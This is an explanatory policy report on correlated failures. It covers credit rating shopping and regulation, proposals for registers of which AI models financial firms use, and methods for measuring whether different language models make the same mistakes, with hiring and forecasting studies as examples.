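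*Rating shopping* means seeking ratings from several agencies and publishing only the most favourable. It inflates published ratings even if every agency is honest. Suppose each agency's grade is right on average, and the agencies' errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one notch. If an issuer publishes the better of two grades, its published rating will be 0.56 notches too high on average. If it publishes the best of three, the rating will be 0.85 notches too high.

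Diversity among the agencies makes this problem worse. If the three agencies' errors have a correlation of 0.9, the best grade is only about 0.27 notches too high, because the issuer is choosing among similar grades. The bias is also larger for assets that are harder to rate, and it doubles if the typical error doubles.

Ratings shopping works only if the issuer can keep worse ratings from being published. Becker and Milbourn point out that this is difficult with US corporate bonds, because S&P and Moody's rate nearly all publicly issued ones whether or not the issuer pays. With a securitisation, the issuer can prevent a rating by withholding information about the pooled assets.

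### Taking ratings out of the rules

Section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act, the US financial reform law of 2010, required federal agencies to remove references to credit ratings from their rules and use other standards of creditworthiness. In principles published that year, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, called on authorities to remove ratings from rules wherever possible and on firms to assess credit risk themselves.

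Credit ratings are hard to replace. US bank regulators gave most corporate loans a flat risk weight of 100%, so a loan to a very safe company needs as much capital as a loan to a risky one. For securitisations, they introduced a formula based mainly on late payments in the pool and how much the pool can lose before the tranche takes losses. Issuers can't shop around for a more lenient formula, but any weakness in it affects all the banks that use it.

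State insurance regulators had already faced the same trade-off. In 2009 they stopped relying on ratings for home-mortgage securities and hired the asset manager PIMCO to estimate the losses for all insurers. This removed the issuer's influence but also replaced several opinions with one.

Ratings remained part of finance. Section 939A does not bind the states, which regulate US insurers, and Basel III still lets countries use ratings in their bank rules. Many private investors also kept using them. An opinion piece in Open Banker complains that CalPERS, the largest US public pension fund, accepts only S&P, Moody's and Fitch in several of its investment programmes. Firms may keep relying on a supplier's judgement, rather than forming their own, after it is removed from the law.

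### Requiring two opinions

Since 2013, an issuer that wants a rating for a structured product in the EU has had to hire at least two agencies that are independent of each other. The benefit depends on how investors combine the agencies' opinions and how many agencies the issuer can choose from.

In the shopping example, suppose the issuer asks three agencies and publishes the best two grades. An investor who relies on the lower published grade is using the middle grade of the three, which is right on average. If the issuer asks five agencies and still publishes the best two, the lower published grade is about half a notch too high on average. A second grade therefore protects investors less as more agencies compete, unless issuers must publish every grade they obtain.

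A change to an important Lehman bond index shows how much the method of combining ratings can matter. Until July 2005, the index classified a bond by the lower of its S&P and Moody's ratings. It then added Fitch and used the middle of the three. A bond with one investment-grade rating and one junk rating had counted as junk, but an investment-grade rating from Fitch would now make it investment grade.

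The EU's 2013 rules also required issuers to change agencies periodically, which is called *rotation*. This rule applied only to re-securitisations, which are built from tranches of other securitisations, as many CDOs were. An agency could rate new re-securitisations with assets from the same source for at most four years. A separate EU ban on most re-securitisations took effect in 2019 and left the rotation rule with almost nothing to regulate, so the EU's experience provides little evidence about whether rotation works.

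Some evidence suggests that smaller agencies can find work in this market. The *CRA Market Share Report* (2025) from ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, shows that DBRS rated 19.5% of the structured products with a rating issued in the EU, although it earned only 1.99% of the industry's revenue there. But DBRS also accounts for about 23% of outstanding ratings of asset-backed securities in the US, according to the SEC (2025), so its European success may have little to do with the double-rating rule.

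### Encouraging competition

The EU also tried to help smaller agencies directly. An issuer that plans to hire two or more agencies must consider at least one with no more than 10% of the market. It can still hire only larger agencies, but it must document that decision.

The effect has been slight at best. The three large agencies had 91.9% of EU revenue in 2024, according to ESMA's latest figures. In 2012, S&P and Moody's had just over 70% between them and Fitch almost 18%, according to Mary Keogh in the Financial Mirror. The 2012 and 2024 figures are not strictly comparable because the UK has since left the EU. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Credit Rating Agency UK market share report for 2024* shows a similar total for the UK.

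| Agency | EU, revenue in 2024 | UK, revenue in 2024 | US, outstanding ratings at end of 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P | 50.42% | 34.87% | 49.96% |
| Moody's | 29.63% | 28.41% | 31.73% |
| Fitch | 11.82% | 28.35% | 12.46% |
| Total | 91.87% | 91.63% | 94.15% |

The three agencies' combined share of US ratings has fallen only slightly from 98.8% in 2007. But this share overstates their dominance, because government bonds account for more than three quarters of all US ratings. Without government bonds, their share is 78.6%, according to the SEC's figures.

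More competition might not have improved the ratings. Becker and Milbourn studied how S&P's and Moody's corporate ratings changed when Fitch became a serious rival. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others, so they could compare industries. In real estate, for example, its average share rose from 17% in 1995–2000 to 42% in 2001–06, but in one group of transport industries it rose only from 12% to 15%.

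Becker and Milbourn tested whether the older agencies' ratings changed more where Fitch gained more ground, after allowing for lasting differences between industries and for changes that affected all industries in the same year. They found three signs of lower quality:

- Ratings rose. When Fitch's share was 14 percentage points higher, about one firm in five had a rating one notch higher. With allowances for each firm's finances and other lasting differences between firms, the effect fell to about one firm in nine.
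- Ratings revealed less about the interest that investors demanded. The link between a bond's rating and its yield was about a third weaker where competition was strong than where it was weak.
- Ratings became worse at predicting default. Where Fitch's share was low, firms that S&P rated as junk were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as investment-grade firms. Where its share was high, they were only 2.2 times as likely.

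The default result is the most striking, but it comes from one version of the analysis, and only about 1% of the roughly 18,650 yearly observations of firms were followed by a default within three years. The change in rating levels was small. Still, all three tests had results in the same direction, and ratings rose more for firms with heavy debts, which have the most to gain from a generous rating.

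Fitch did not choose its industries at random, so something else could have caused both its growth and the decline in rating quality. Becker and Milbourn checked the most likely explanations. Fitch's share was not related to growth in an industry's borrowing. Companies' accounts predicted default just as well in industries where Fitch had a large share, so Fitch had not just entered industries that were harder to judge. Rating shopping doesn't explain the pattern either, because the bonds Fitch rated tended to have slightly lower grades from S&P and Moody's.

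One explanation for why competition can make ratings less accurate is that an agency protects its reputation because a good name brings future profits. Competition reduces those profits, so the agency has less to lose by giving a client the rating it wants. The temptation to do so is stronger because it takes years to discover that a rating was wrong.

Competition does not always have this effect. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality?* found that it weakened the tendency to inflate ratings of governments. Becker and Milbourn also cite research finding that a second agency improved the quality of insurers' ratings and that competition had good effects among stock analysts. Investors pay the analysts indirectly and can soon see whether their forecasts were right. Corporate bonds are also a different market from mortgage securities, where Fitch was already well established.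 Becker and Milbourn's study is therefore a reason not to assume that more suppliers mean better judgements, but it does not prove that they mean worse ones.

### When a second opinion adds information

The risk floor applies to rating agencies as well as models. If two agencies have equally large errors with a correlation of 0.9, averaging their opinions reduces the error variance by only 5%, compared with 50% if the errors are independent.

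The first requirement is different data, because a better analyst with the same records of rising US house prices would still have had little evidence about a national fall. Records of housing crashes in other countries would have provided some. Independent checks on borrowers' incomes would also have helped, because an agency that relies on the issuer's description of a mortgage pool cannot catch what the issuer leaves out.

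A bank that knows an agency's model can design a pool that barely qualifies for triple-A, but this is harder to do with two dissimilar models at once, which is another reason for agencies to use different methods. The agencies must also reach their conclusions separately. Becker and Milbourn suggest that agencies may prefer not to stray far from one another's published ratings, which would hide some of the disagreement that makes a second opinion useful.

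Finally, whoever pays for an assessment must not be able to choose its result. Charging investors instead of issuers does not fully solve this problem, because investors sometimes want inflated ratings too. US life insurers can hold less capital against bonds with higher ratings, and they increasingly buy bonds with *private-letter ratings*, which the public cannot see. Specialised agencies rated about 7,000 private securities in 2023, up from roughly 2,000 in 2019, according to IMF figures in Institutional Investor. The three large agencies rated about 1,000 in each of those years.

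A 2026 study by researchers at Columbia Business School found that privately rated debt was about twice as likely to incur a credit loss as publicly rated debt with the same grade, The Royal Gazette reports. That amounts to a rating two or three notches too high, although the loss rates were below 1%. The rating agency KBRA objects that the study's conclusions depend on assumptions that go beyond its data, according to Private Equity Wire.

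In *Market Knows Best*, Drexler and Polacek (2026) also estimate that these bonds carry extra risk equal to three rating notches. But they attribute much of it to the difficulty of selling the bonds, so the agencies' judgements of default risk may be more accurate than the three-notch total suggests. They found that the insurers most affected by a proposed increase in capital charges greatly expanded their use of private ratings, which fits the suspicion that insurers use these ratings to reduce the capital they must hold.

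Alternatively, a public body could assign rating agencies to issuers. The SEC published a report on assigned ratings in 2012, listed among its *Office of Credit Ratings Reports and Studies*, but US issuers still choose their own agencies. Assignment would stop issuers from shopping for ratings, and it could also be used for the AI evaluators whom developers now select and pay. Its main weakness is that agencies could get work without being good at it, so the public body would have to judge their competence. That can conflict with the aim of bringing in new opinions. Bloomberg's *SEC Questions Egan-Jones Over Bid to Again Rate Government Debt* (2026) reported that when the small agency Egan-Jones applied to rate government debt and asset-backed securities again, the SEC questioned whether it had the resources to do so with integrity. The SEC rejected the application that August.

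## Finding out which organisations depend on which models

US regulators knew which rating agencies banks relied on because the regulators had approved those agencies. No rule specifies which AI model a bank must use, so regulators have to ask banks which ones they use. A bank can answer honestly and still be wrong, because it may not know which model is inside a product it has bought.

### What a register would record

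A useful register would have an entry for each important use of AI, because one firm may use several models for different work. The table shows an invented entry for a bank that screens payments for fraud.

| Field | Example entry | Use to a regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | The software vendor, and the developer of the model inside its product | Finding out who can fix a fault |
| Base model and version | Model M, version 2.1 | Finding everyone with the same fault |
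| Task | Deciding which payments to hold | Judging what a failure would disrupt |
| Autonomy | The model holds payments, and staff review them within four hours | Judging whether people could catch an error in time |
| Share of decisions | 90% of customers' payments | Judging the size of a failure |
| Fallback | An older system that can check 30% of payments | Judging how long the bank could cope |

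The version matters because a provider can change a model without changing its name. If only version 2.1 has a fault, banks still using version 2.0 are unaffected, but a regulator who knows only the model's name would have to warn the users of both versions. Some products send each request to whichever of several models is cheapest or best suited. Their entries would need to list the models and the share of requests each one handles.

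Fallbacks can also fail collectively. Suppose fifty banks use one provider and each names the same second provider as its fallback, but the second provider has spare capacity for only ten. Each plan looks sound on its own, so someone would have to read all fifty together to see the shortage.

### What the British surveys found

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) have surveyed financial firms about AI since 2019. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (Bank of England, 2024) reports replies from 118 firms, which were asked to name their top three suppliers of cloud computing, models and data. The three leading model suppliers accounted for 44% of all those named, up from 18% in 2022. The equivalent shares in 2024 were 73% for cloud computing and 33% for data.

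The rise from 18% to 44% is large, but the percentages measure how often firms named a supplier, not how much they used it. A large bank with fifty uses of a model counts no more than a small broker with one. If every firm used the same model but ranked its supplier fourth, that supplier would not appear at all.

The latest edition of the survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), came out in October. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms replied and 105 of them completed the full survey. The three largest cloud and computing providers accounted for 79% of the relationships firms reported. Participation was voluntary, according to Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026), and the regulators warned against direct comparisons with earlier years because the respondents and questions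 had changed.

Third parties supplied 53% of the AI systems that UK financial firms rated as high materiality, meaning those with the greatest impact on the business, up from 35% in 2024 (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). The total number of high-materiality systems also rose, so the number from third parties must have grown by more than half. Some or all of that growth may be because more firms replied.

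The 2026 survey also covered *agents*, AI systems that can carry out a series of actions instead of only answering questions. Among the 105 firms that completed the full survey, 80% had agents that supported human decisions. Some firms had also given agents more freedom:

- 46% had agents that could act within preset rules.
- 22% had agents that needed human approval only for certain actions.
- 2% had agents that could start and complete actions with little human involvement at the time.

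No more than 9% of firms used agents, or planned to within a year, for sensitive work such as executing trades, starting payments or approving outcomes for customers. In November the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee judged that the use of agents in systemically important functions was still limited, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). That is reassuring for now, but the survey figures are counts of firms, regardless of size. For example, 2% of 105 is about two firms, and the risk would be much greater if those two were major banks rather than small brokers.

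Many firms would struggle to fill in the field for the base model. Wraight reports that only 24% of respondents said they had deep knowledge of the AI systems they bought, compared with 77% for those they built. For bought systems, 81% relied on the vendor's assurances and on contracts. Requiring a bank to name the model is therefore of little use unless the vendor has to tell the bank which model it uses.

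### Measuring concentration

Economists often measure concentration with the *Herfindahl–Hirschman index*, which adds up the squares of the suppliers' percentage shares. The index is close to 0 when there are many tiny suppliers and reaches 10,000 when one supplier has the whole market. Suppose four suppliers' models make 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the decisions in a market:

40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000

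Now suppose the two smallest suppliers turn out to build their products on the largest one's model. That model is then behind 70% of decisions:

70² + 30² = 4,900 + 900 = 5,800

Dividing the index by 10,000 gives the chance that two decisions picked at random depend on the same model. A regulator who counts brand names would put that chance at 30%, when it is 58%. US competition authorities treat a market as highly concentrated once the index passes 1,800.

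Brand names can also make a market look more concentrated than it is. If the supplier with 40% sells two unrelated models with 20% each, and the other three suppliers are independent, the index falls from 3,000 to 2,200.

The British figure of 44% for the top three model suppliers is not enough to calculate the index. If all other suppliers were tiny, the index would be about 650 with the 44% split equally among the three, and about 1,900 with nearly all of it held by one. A regulator would also need a separate index for each task, because a model with a small share of all AI use may still handle most fraud checks.

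### What supplier registers miss

Since January 2025 the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of all their contracts for information technology services. Firms use a standard template that covers the supplier, the business function that depends on it and how hard the supplier would be to replace. For the most important functions, they also list subcontractors. The European authorities use the registers to decide which suppliers to oversee directly, and they had designated 19 by mid-2026, according to Linklaters (2026).

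These registers are the best available starting point, because firms already have to keep them and the format is the same across the EU. But they are organised around contracts, and the template has no field for a base model or its version. If a software company adds an AI assistant to a product that a bank already uses, the bank's entry may stay the same. A bank can also download an *open-weight* model, which anyone can run on their own computers, without having a supplier to list, so the registers might not show any connection between a hundred banks running the same one.

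According to Linklaters, UK firms will have to report more detail from 2027 about the third parties they rely on. This should help with outages at shared suppliers, but it will probably do less to reveal shared models, because these reports are also organised around suppliers.

The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (October 2025) sets out indicators that national authorities could track, including dependence on third parties and concentration among suppliers. It found that most authorities were at an early stage of this work, partly because they lacked data and had no agreed definitions. The indicators are suggestions about what data to collect, so they don't show which banks share a model today.

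The ECB reached a similar conclusion about the data in November 2026. *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (Weistroffer, 2026), published in the ECB's *Financial Stability Review*, drew on surveys and on evidence from banks and investment funds. According to EconoTimes, the surveys were not directly comparable because they used different definitions, populations and questions. The *Review*'s foreword warns of "heavy reliance on a small cluster of third-party providers" (ECB, 2026).

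The ECB study also covers banks' indirect dependence on AI through the companies they lend to, which a register of banks' own systems would miss. If a bank has lent to fifty call centres that all run on the same model, a long outage could cause many of them to default at the same time, even if the bank uses no AI itself. Weistroffer's study includes a new indicator of companies' exposure to opportunities and risks from AI, and the exposed companies were mainly in information technology and finance.

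The registers also omit the AI that customers use themselves. According to Business Quarter, the Financial Policy Committee is concerned that widespread use of autonomous systems could speed up movements of deposits. If thousands of savers let the same assistant choose where to keep their money, it could move their deposits out of a bank very quickly, and the bank would have no contract with the assistant's provider.

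### Links behind the names

Even a complete list of base models would leave out some reasons for models to fail together, such as shared training data. *Picking on the Same Person*, the 2022 study of algorithmic monoculture, found that sharing training data reliably made outcomes more alike, while sharing a base model had mixed effects that depended on how developers adapted it. A register that recorded only base models could therefore miss the stronger link to similar outcomes. elmerdata (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture*, points out that people often misreport the study as finding that the shared base model is the main cause.

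Training data is much harder to record than a model's name. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. Such a summary can show that two providers collected text from the same large websites, but it isn't detailed enough to measure how much of their data overlaps. For a narrow product, such as a credit-scoring model, it is more practical to ask whether the developer bought records from the same credit bureau as its competitors.

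A developer can also train a new model on the answers of an existing one, a method called *distillation*. This is usually cheaper than collecting new data, but the new model can learn the older one's mistakes along with its skills. The two models may have different names, and different owners who have no contract with each other. Developers also have a reason not to disclose distillation, since many providers forbid customers to use their models' outputs to train competing models.

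The connection between two models can be hard to detect in their training data. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a model a preference, such as liking owls, and had it produce lists of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers picked up the same preference, although the lists never mentioned owls. The transfer occurred when both models started from the same base model and generally failed when they did not. Removing suspicious examples from the training data may therefore not separate two related models, which is another reason to record where each model came from. Only the developer can supply that information, because a bank that buys the finished product cannot work it out.

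### What is known about hiring

Outside finance, most figures show how many organisations use AI but not which models they use. About 20% of EU enterprises used at least one AI technology in 2025, according to Eurostat figures reported by EconoTimes. In the US, elmerdata reports that 58% of 1,500 hiring managers surveyed by the company Resume Genius said they used AI to screen applicants. A regulator can't tell from either figure whether an applicant rejected by one employer will be screened by the same model at the next.

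*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied that question directly, using records from pymetrics, a company that assessed job applicants by how they played online games. The records covered about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the client's current employees in a role from random people in pymetrics' database. If the model gave an applicant a low score, the employer was unlikely to consider that person further.

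The number of links a regulator finds depends greatly on whether it records suppliers or models. A register of suppliers would link all 156 employers through pymetrics, in 12,090 pairs, but only 142 of those pairs (about 1.2%) shared at least one model. The researchers matched models by identification number, so they may have missed cases where pymetrics gave the same model two numbers.

Neither count is a good predictor of who gets rejected everywhere, because different pymetrics models also tended to reject the same people. Among applicants to four positions, 10% received no recommendation. The average model rejected 41.8% of applications, so four independent decisions at that rate would have left about 3% with none. Among applicants to ten positions, 4% received no recommendation. Bommasani and colleagues also adjusted for how selective each position was, and still found more people rejected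 everywhere than independent decisions would produce.

This is probably because the models used the same measurements. Twelve of the games were the same for every position, and pymetrics reused a person's results for 330 days. If an applicant played badly one afternoon, those results could affect their applications to several employers for most of a year. None of the fields in the invented bank entry would show this link, so a register should also record important data that several models share.

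Some applicants may have been rejected everywhere because they were unsuited to the jobs. To test this, the researchers had pymetrics score 939 applicants with 495 of its models. At least 52 models recommended each applicant, so nobody was unsuitable for everything. The researchers then simulated people applying more widely, but only to positions connected with their original choices through other applicants. Applicants needed 25 applications to bring their chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions were independent. These results make it less likely that unsuitability alone explains the rejections, but they don't show how many of the rejections were mistakes.

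The researchers also compared their results with an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. Rejections were spread across applicants about as they would be if each company had decided independently. But this comparison is weaker than it looks. The experimenters had designed the applications to be equally appealing, so there was little reason for any one applicant to be rejected everywhere, whether or not the companies shared an algorithm.

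Bommasani and colleagues recommend that agencies monitor algorithmic monoculture as a distinct risk, according to elmerdata, who adds that no agency currently does. New York City's Local Law 144, for example, requires a yearly bias audit of certain hiring tools, which checks whether a tool treats demographic groups differently but not how many employers use it.

The same law also shows the risk of relying on firms to report honestly. The New York State Comptroller's auditors reviewed 32 companies and found at least 17 potential compliance problems, where the city's department had found one. A register built from employers' declarations would need similar checks, because the firms with the most to hide would otherwise be the easiest to miss.

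### Cost, secrecy and security

Regulators could start with large firms and important systems instead of recording every AI system, which would spare most small firms the paperwork. In the 2026 British survey, the ten firms with the most systems had 43% of the total, and firms rated only about 7% of systems as high materiality. But each firm judges importance by the effect on its own business, so this approach could miss a tool that matters little to any one of 500 small lenders but could matter a great deal if it failed at all of them.

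Providers could fill much of that gap at lower cost, because they already know which customers pay for which model. Reports from a handful of providers might cover thousands of small firms. But a provider often doesn't know what its customers use the model for or what fallback they have, and it may not know who the final user is if another company resells the model. Regulators would get the most reliable information by collecting reports from both providers and the organisations that use their models, and checking them against each other.

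Vendors may object that the identity of the model inside their product is a trade secret. A customer who knew it might go straight to the developer and pay less. That is a reasonable argument against publishing the register, but a weak one against telling a regulator in confidence. The pymetrics study shows that confidential access can work even with outside researchers, who signed non-disclosure agreements to protect company information while pymetrics had no right to edit or veto their findings. A regulator could publish the concentration figures with codes in place of suppliers' names, although readers could probably guess the largest suppliers.

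The security risk is more serious. An attacker who obtained the register would learn which model to target to disrupt the most banks, and which of those banks had no working fallback. Firms already worry about such attacks. In the 2026 survey, 57% rated the risk of criminals exploiting AI-related cyber threats at scale as high or severe, and 80% expected it to reach that level within one to three years, according to DIGIT.

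Attackers can already guess many of the main targets, since the UK government has publicly named Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle companies as critical third parties. Details of fallbacks would be far more useful to them. Regulators could leave those details with each bank's supervisor and keep only a simple rating in the central register. This would make a theft less damaging, but it would slow the response in an emergency because officials would first have to gather the details.

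Suppose a provider discovers that version 2.1 of its model has started approving fraudulent payments. If the regulator had a register, it could contact the affected banks the same day. Otherwise, it would have to rely on the provider's customer list, which may leave out banks that bought the model through another company, or write to every bank and hope that each knows which models its software uses.

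Even if agents still do little systemically important work, regulators need regular data to notice when that changes, and a voluntary survey every two years could miss the change for many months. A confidential register that covers large firms, important uses and the main providers therefore seems justified. The case for a complete register is much weaker, because many entries would be out of date soon after firms submitted them and every extra detail would make the register more valuable to a thief.

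## Measuring whether different models make the same mistakes

A regulator with a complete register would know which banks use models from different companies, but not whether those models fail on the same cases. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) report a large test in which Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, were both wrong on about 22% of the questions and gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. The researchers knew of no public link between the two models.

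Counting suppliers would treat two models from different vendors as independent, even if they make the same mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which is about AI-written software, calls vendor labels weak evidence of independence, partly because vendors evaluate their models with the same tests. In trading simulations, Ross and colleagues found that having the same provider did not predict whether two models would err together. Finding out whether models share mistakes requires testing them on the same cases.

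### Counting identical wrong answers

The basic procedure is simple:

1. Collect cases that resemble the models' real work and have answers that people have checked.
2. Run every model on all the cases with the same instructions.
3. For each pair of models, keep the cases that both got wrong.
4. Count how often the two gave the same wrong answer.
5. Compare the results with what chance and the models' accuracy would produce.

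Suppose two models each answer 1,000 questions with four options and get 300 wrong. They have 200 wrong answers on the same questions, and on 120 of these questions they choose the same wrong option. Their *shared-error rate*, the share of identical answers among the questions both get wrong, is 60%. Each question has three wrong options, so models that picked among them at random would match about 33% of the time. With 200 questions, the margin of error on the 60% rate is about 7 percentage points, so luck does not explain the gap. With only 20 such questions, the margin would be about 21 points.

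The number of errors two models would share by chance depends on their accuracy. Each model here misses 300 of the 1,000 questions. If their errors were independent, they would have about 90 misses in common (30% of 300), but they have 200.

| Measure | In the example | If errors were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Both models wrong, among all questions | 20% | 9% |
| Same wrong answer, among questions both get wrong | 60% | 33% |
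| Same wrong answer, among all questions | 12% | 3% |

The right measure depends on the decision. A loan application has only one wrong outcome, so two models that are both wrong always make the same error. The shared-error rate is therefore always 100%, which makes it useless, and a regulator should look instead at how often both models are wrong. The shared-error rate is useful for models that choose which of a hundred shares to sell, because it matters a lot whether they make the same bad choice.

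### Testing more than 350 models

Kim and colleagues applied the shared-error rate to two public leaderboards, which rank models by their scores on standard questions.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Average shared-error rate | Rate by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33.3% |

The Hugging Face rate is lower than the Helm rate only because most Hugging Face questions have ten options. It is more than three times the chance rate, while the Helm rate is less than twice the chance rate. Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on Helm shared more errors than chance would produce.

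Kim and colleagues then looked for features that predicted a high rate of shared errors. After allowing for accuracy, having the same developer added 6.6 percentage points to the rate on Hugging Face but only 2.2 on Helm. A shared architecture (the same underlying design) added 7.6 points on Hugging Face, the only leaderboard with that information. Models of similar size also shared more errors on Hugging Face, and more accurate models shared more errors on both leaderboards. Together, the recorded features explained 34% of the variation between pairs of models on Hugging Face and 61% on Helm, so a regulator who knew these features for two models would still have to test how often they make the same mistakes.

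The third dataset was closer to real use. Twenty models rated how well 60 résumés suited 30 job descriptions, and the researchers rated 450 of the 1,800 combinations by hand. For two typical models from different companies, the differences between their ratings and the human ones had a correlation of about 0.65. That probably overstates how similar the models' errors are, because an odd human rating adds the same apparent error to every model.

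### A simulated job market

Kim and colleagues used these ratings to simulate hiring. In the first version, up to 20 firms had the same job to fill and each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If all the firms used the same model, 75% would get none.

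These numbers measure how similar the rankings were, but not how many good applicants were denied an interview. Twenty perfect models would also agree on the best 25% of applicants and leave the other 75% without an interview.

The second version had 60 applicants and 30 firms with one vacancy each, so half the applicants went without a job under any arrangement. Averaged over 1,500 simulated markets, the results were mixed:

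- A single shared model was worst for employers among the arrangements that used language models, because the applicants whom people had rated highest were less likely to be hired. Employers did best when they used the latest models from several companies, which were more alike than a random selection but also more accurate.
- Applicants who found work got jobs higher on their own lists when firms shared a model. The favoured applicants received several offers and could choose.
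- Sending 30 applications instead of one made an applicant about seven times as likely to be hired if firms ranked at random, but only about twice as likely if they shared a model. Sharing therefore reduced the advantage of people with time to apply widely.

A high shared-error rate alone therefore does not show that employers should switch models, because the less similar models they switch to could be worse at recognising good applicants.

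### Correcting for accuracy

Two good models agree often simply because both are usually right. If their errors are independent and each is 90% accurate, both will be right on 81% of questions, compared with 25% for two models that are each 50% accurate. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure that removes this effect, called chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA):

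CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

In the earlier example, both models were right on 600 questions and gave the same wrong answer on 120, so observed agreement is 0.72. Each model is 70% accurate, and two wrong answers match by chance a third of the time:

Expected agreement = 0.7 × 0.7 + (0.3 × 0.3) / 3 = 0.52

CAPA = (0.72 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.42

A score of 0 means the models agree as often as independent models with the same accuracy would, and 1 is the maximum. An older measure, error consistency, checks only whether both models are right or both are wrong, so two models that were always wrong in different ways would count as identical.

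CAPA can also use the probability that a model assigns to each option. If one model puts 51% on "yes" and another puts 49%, their answers differ but their probabilities are nearly the same. If a model's probabilities are not disclosed, the calculation assigns 100% to its chosen answer.

Goel and colleagues used CAPA to compare 130 models with others of similar ability from different developers, and found that the mistakes of more capable models overlapped more. They used multiple-choice questions because there is no reliable equivalent of CAPA for free text. CAPA also treats all wrong answers alike, even though valuing a €300,000 house at €310,000 is a much smaller mistake than valuing it at €3 million.

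A lower correlation does not guarantee fewer joint failures, either. If two models have error rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, then:

Chance that both are wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂)]

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36. Together, they accept the same 9.8% of false claims. Replacing one with a model that accepts 25% of false claims, but lowers the correlation to 0.26, only reduces the joint figure to 9.5%. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, also found that a lower correlation reduced shared errors only slightly. They used simple classifiers to read 15 models' judgements from their internal activity. The correlation was 0.26 for pairs from different model families and 0.36 for pairs from the same family, but both models still accepted 8.9% of false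 claims in cross-family pairs, compared with 9.8% in same-family pairs. With a second type of classifier, the cross-family pairs did slightly worse than the same-family pairs.

### When every model fails

Pairwise results can also fail to show whether all the models make the same mistake at once, which is what worries a regulator most. Suppose models A, B and C each get two of four questions wrong. In one case, all three get the first question wrong, and each gets a different one of the remaining questions wrong. In another case, all three get the first question right, but A and B get the second wrong, A and C the third, and B and C the fourth. Every pair shares exactly one error in both cases, so the pairwise correlations are identical, but all three models get the same question wrong only in the first case.

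*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports results for 67 models from 21 providers. Every model got the same 5.2% of mathematics problems wrong, about two and a half times the share predicted by a standard statistical model based on pairwise correlations. The size of this estimate is uncertain because it depends on only 17 of 330 problems, but a regulator can easily count such cases directly once every model has answered the same questions.

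### Predicting shared mistakes from ordinary writing

All these methods need questions with known answers, which are expensive to produce. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) instead tried to predict shared errors from how models answer everyday requests. Their method estimates how similarly two models produce text, but it cannot show what data they were trained on or whether one learned from the other.

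The method relies on file compression, which shortens text by exploiting repeated patterns. If two responses compress to 1,000 bytes each and to 1,600 bytes together, the second adds 600 bytes, for a distance of 0.6. Two responses with nothing in common would have a distance near 1. Length and choice of characters also affect the distance, so Tieman and Markou shuffled the bytes of every response and measured the distances again. They then removed the part of the original distances that the shuffled distances could predict, leaving a measure of how differently the models order and structure their writing.

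They calculated this for 38 models from 20 providers, using responses to 100 open-ended prompts, and compared it with the same models' errors on ten unrelated benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). Models whose writing differed more shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, after allowing for accuracy and for differences in what the responses meant. The average correlation was a modest −0.216, and only four of the ten results were statistically clear on their own. The correlation fell by about half when they used better software to compare the meanings. Without the shuffling step, the relationship disappeared or reversed.

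Tieman and Markou also used the measure to choose groups of five models that answer by majority vote. The selected groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for groups whose models were just as accurate individually. The measure needs neither an answer key nor the provider's help, so a regulator could use it to decide which models to test first. The association is much too weak for a regulator to certify that two models are independent.

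### Shared errors in forecasting

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probability of 568 events on the forecasting site Metaculus. Each error was the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. The three models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and removing questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training made almost no difference. Under the averaging formula, three models with that correlation are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, though Spiro gives 1.3.

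But forecasters can have highly correlated errors without sharing any bias. If an event has a 30% chance, forecasters who say 25% and 35% will both be far off if it happens and fairly close if it doesn't. Spiro compares the models with human forecasters, whose errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, but those figures come from earlier research on different questions. The result shows that averaging these three models would barely improve their forecasts, but it is weaker evidence that they reason alike.

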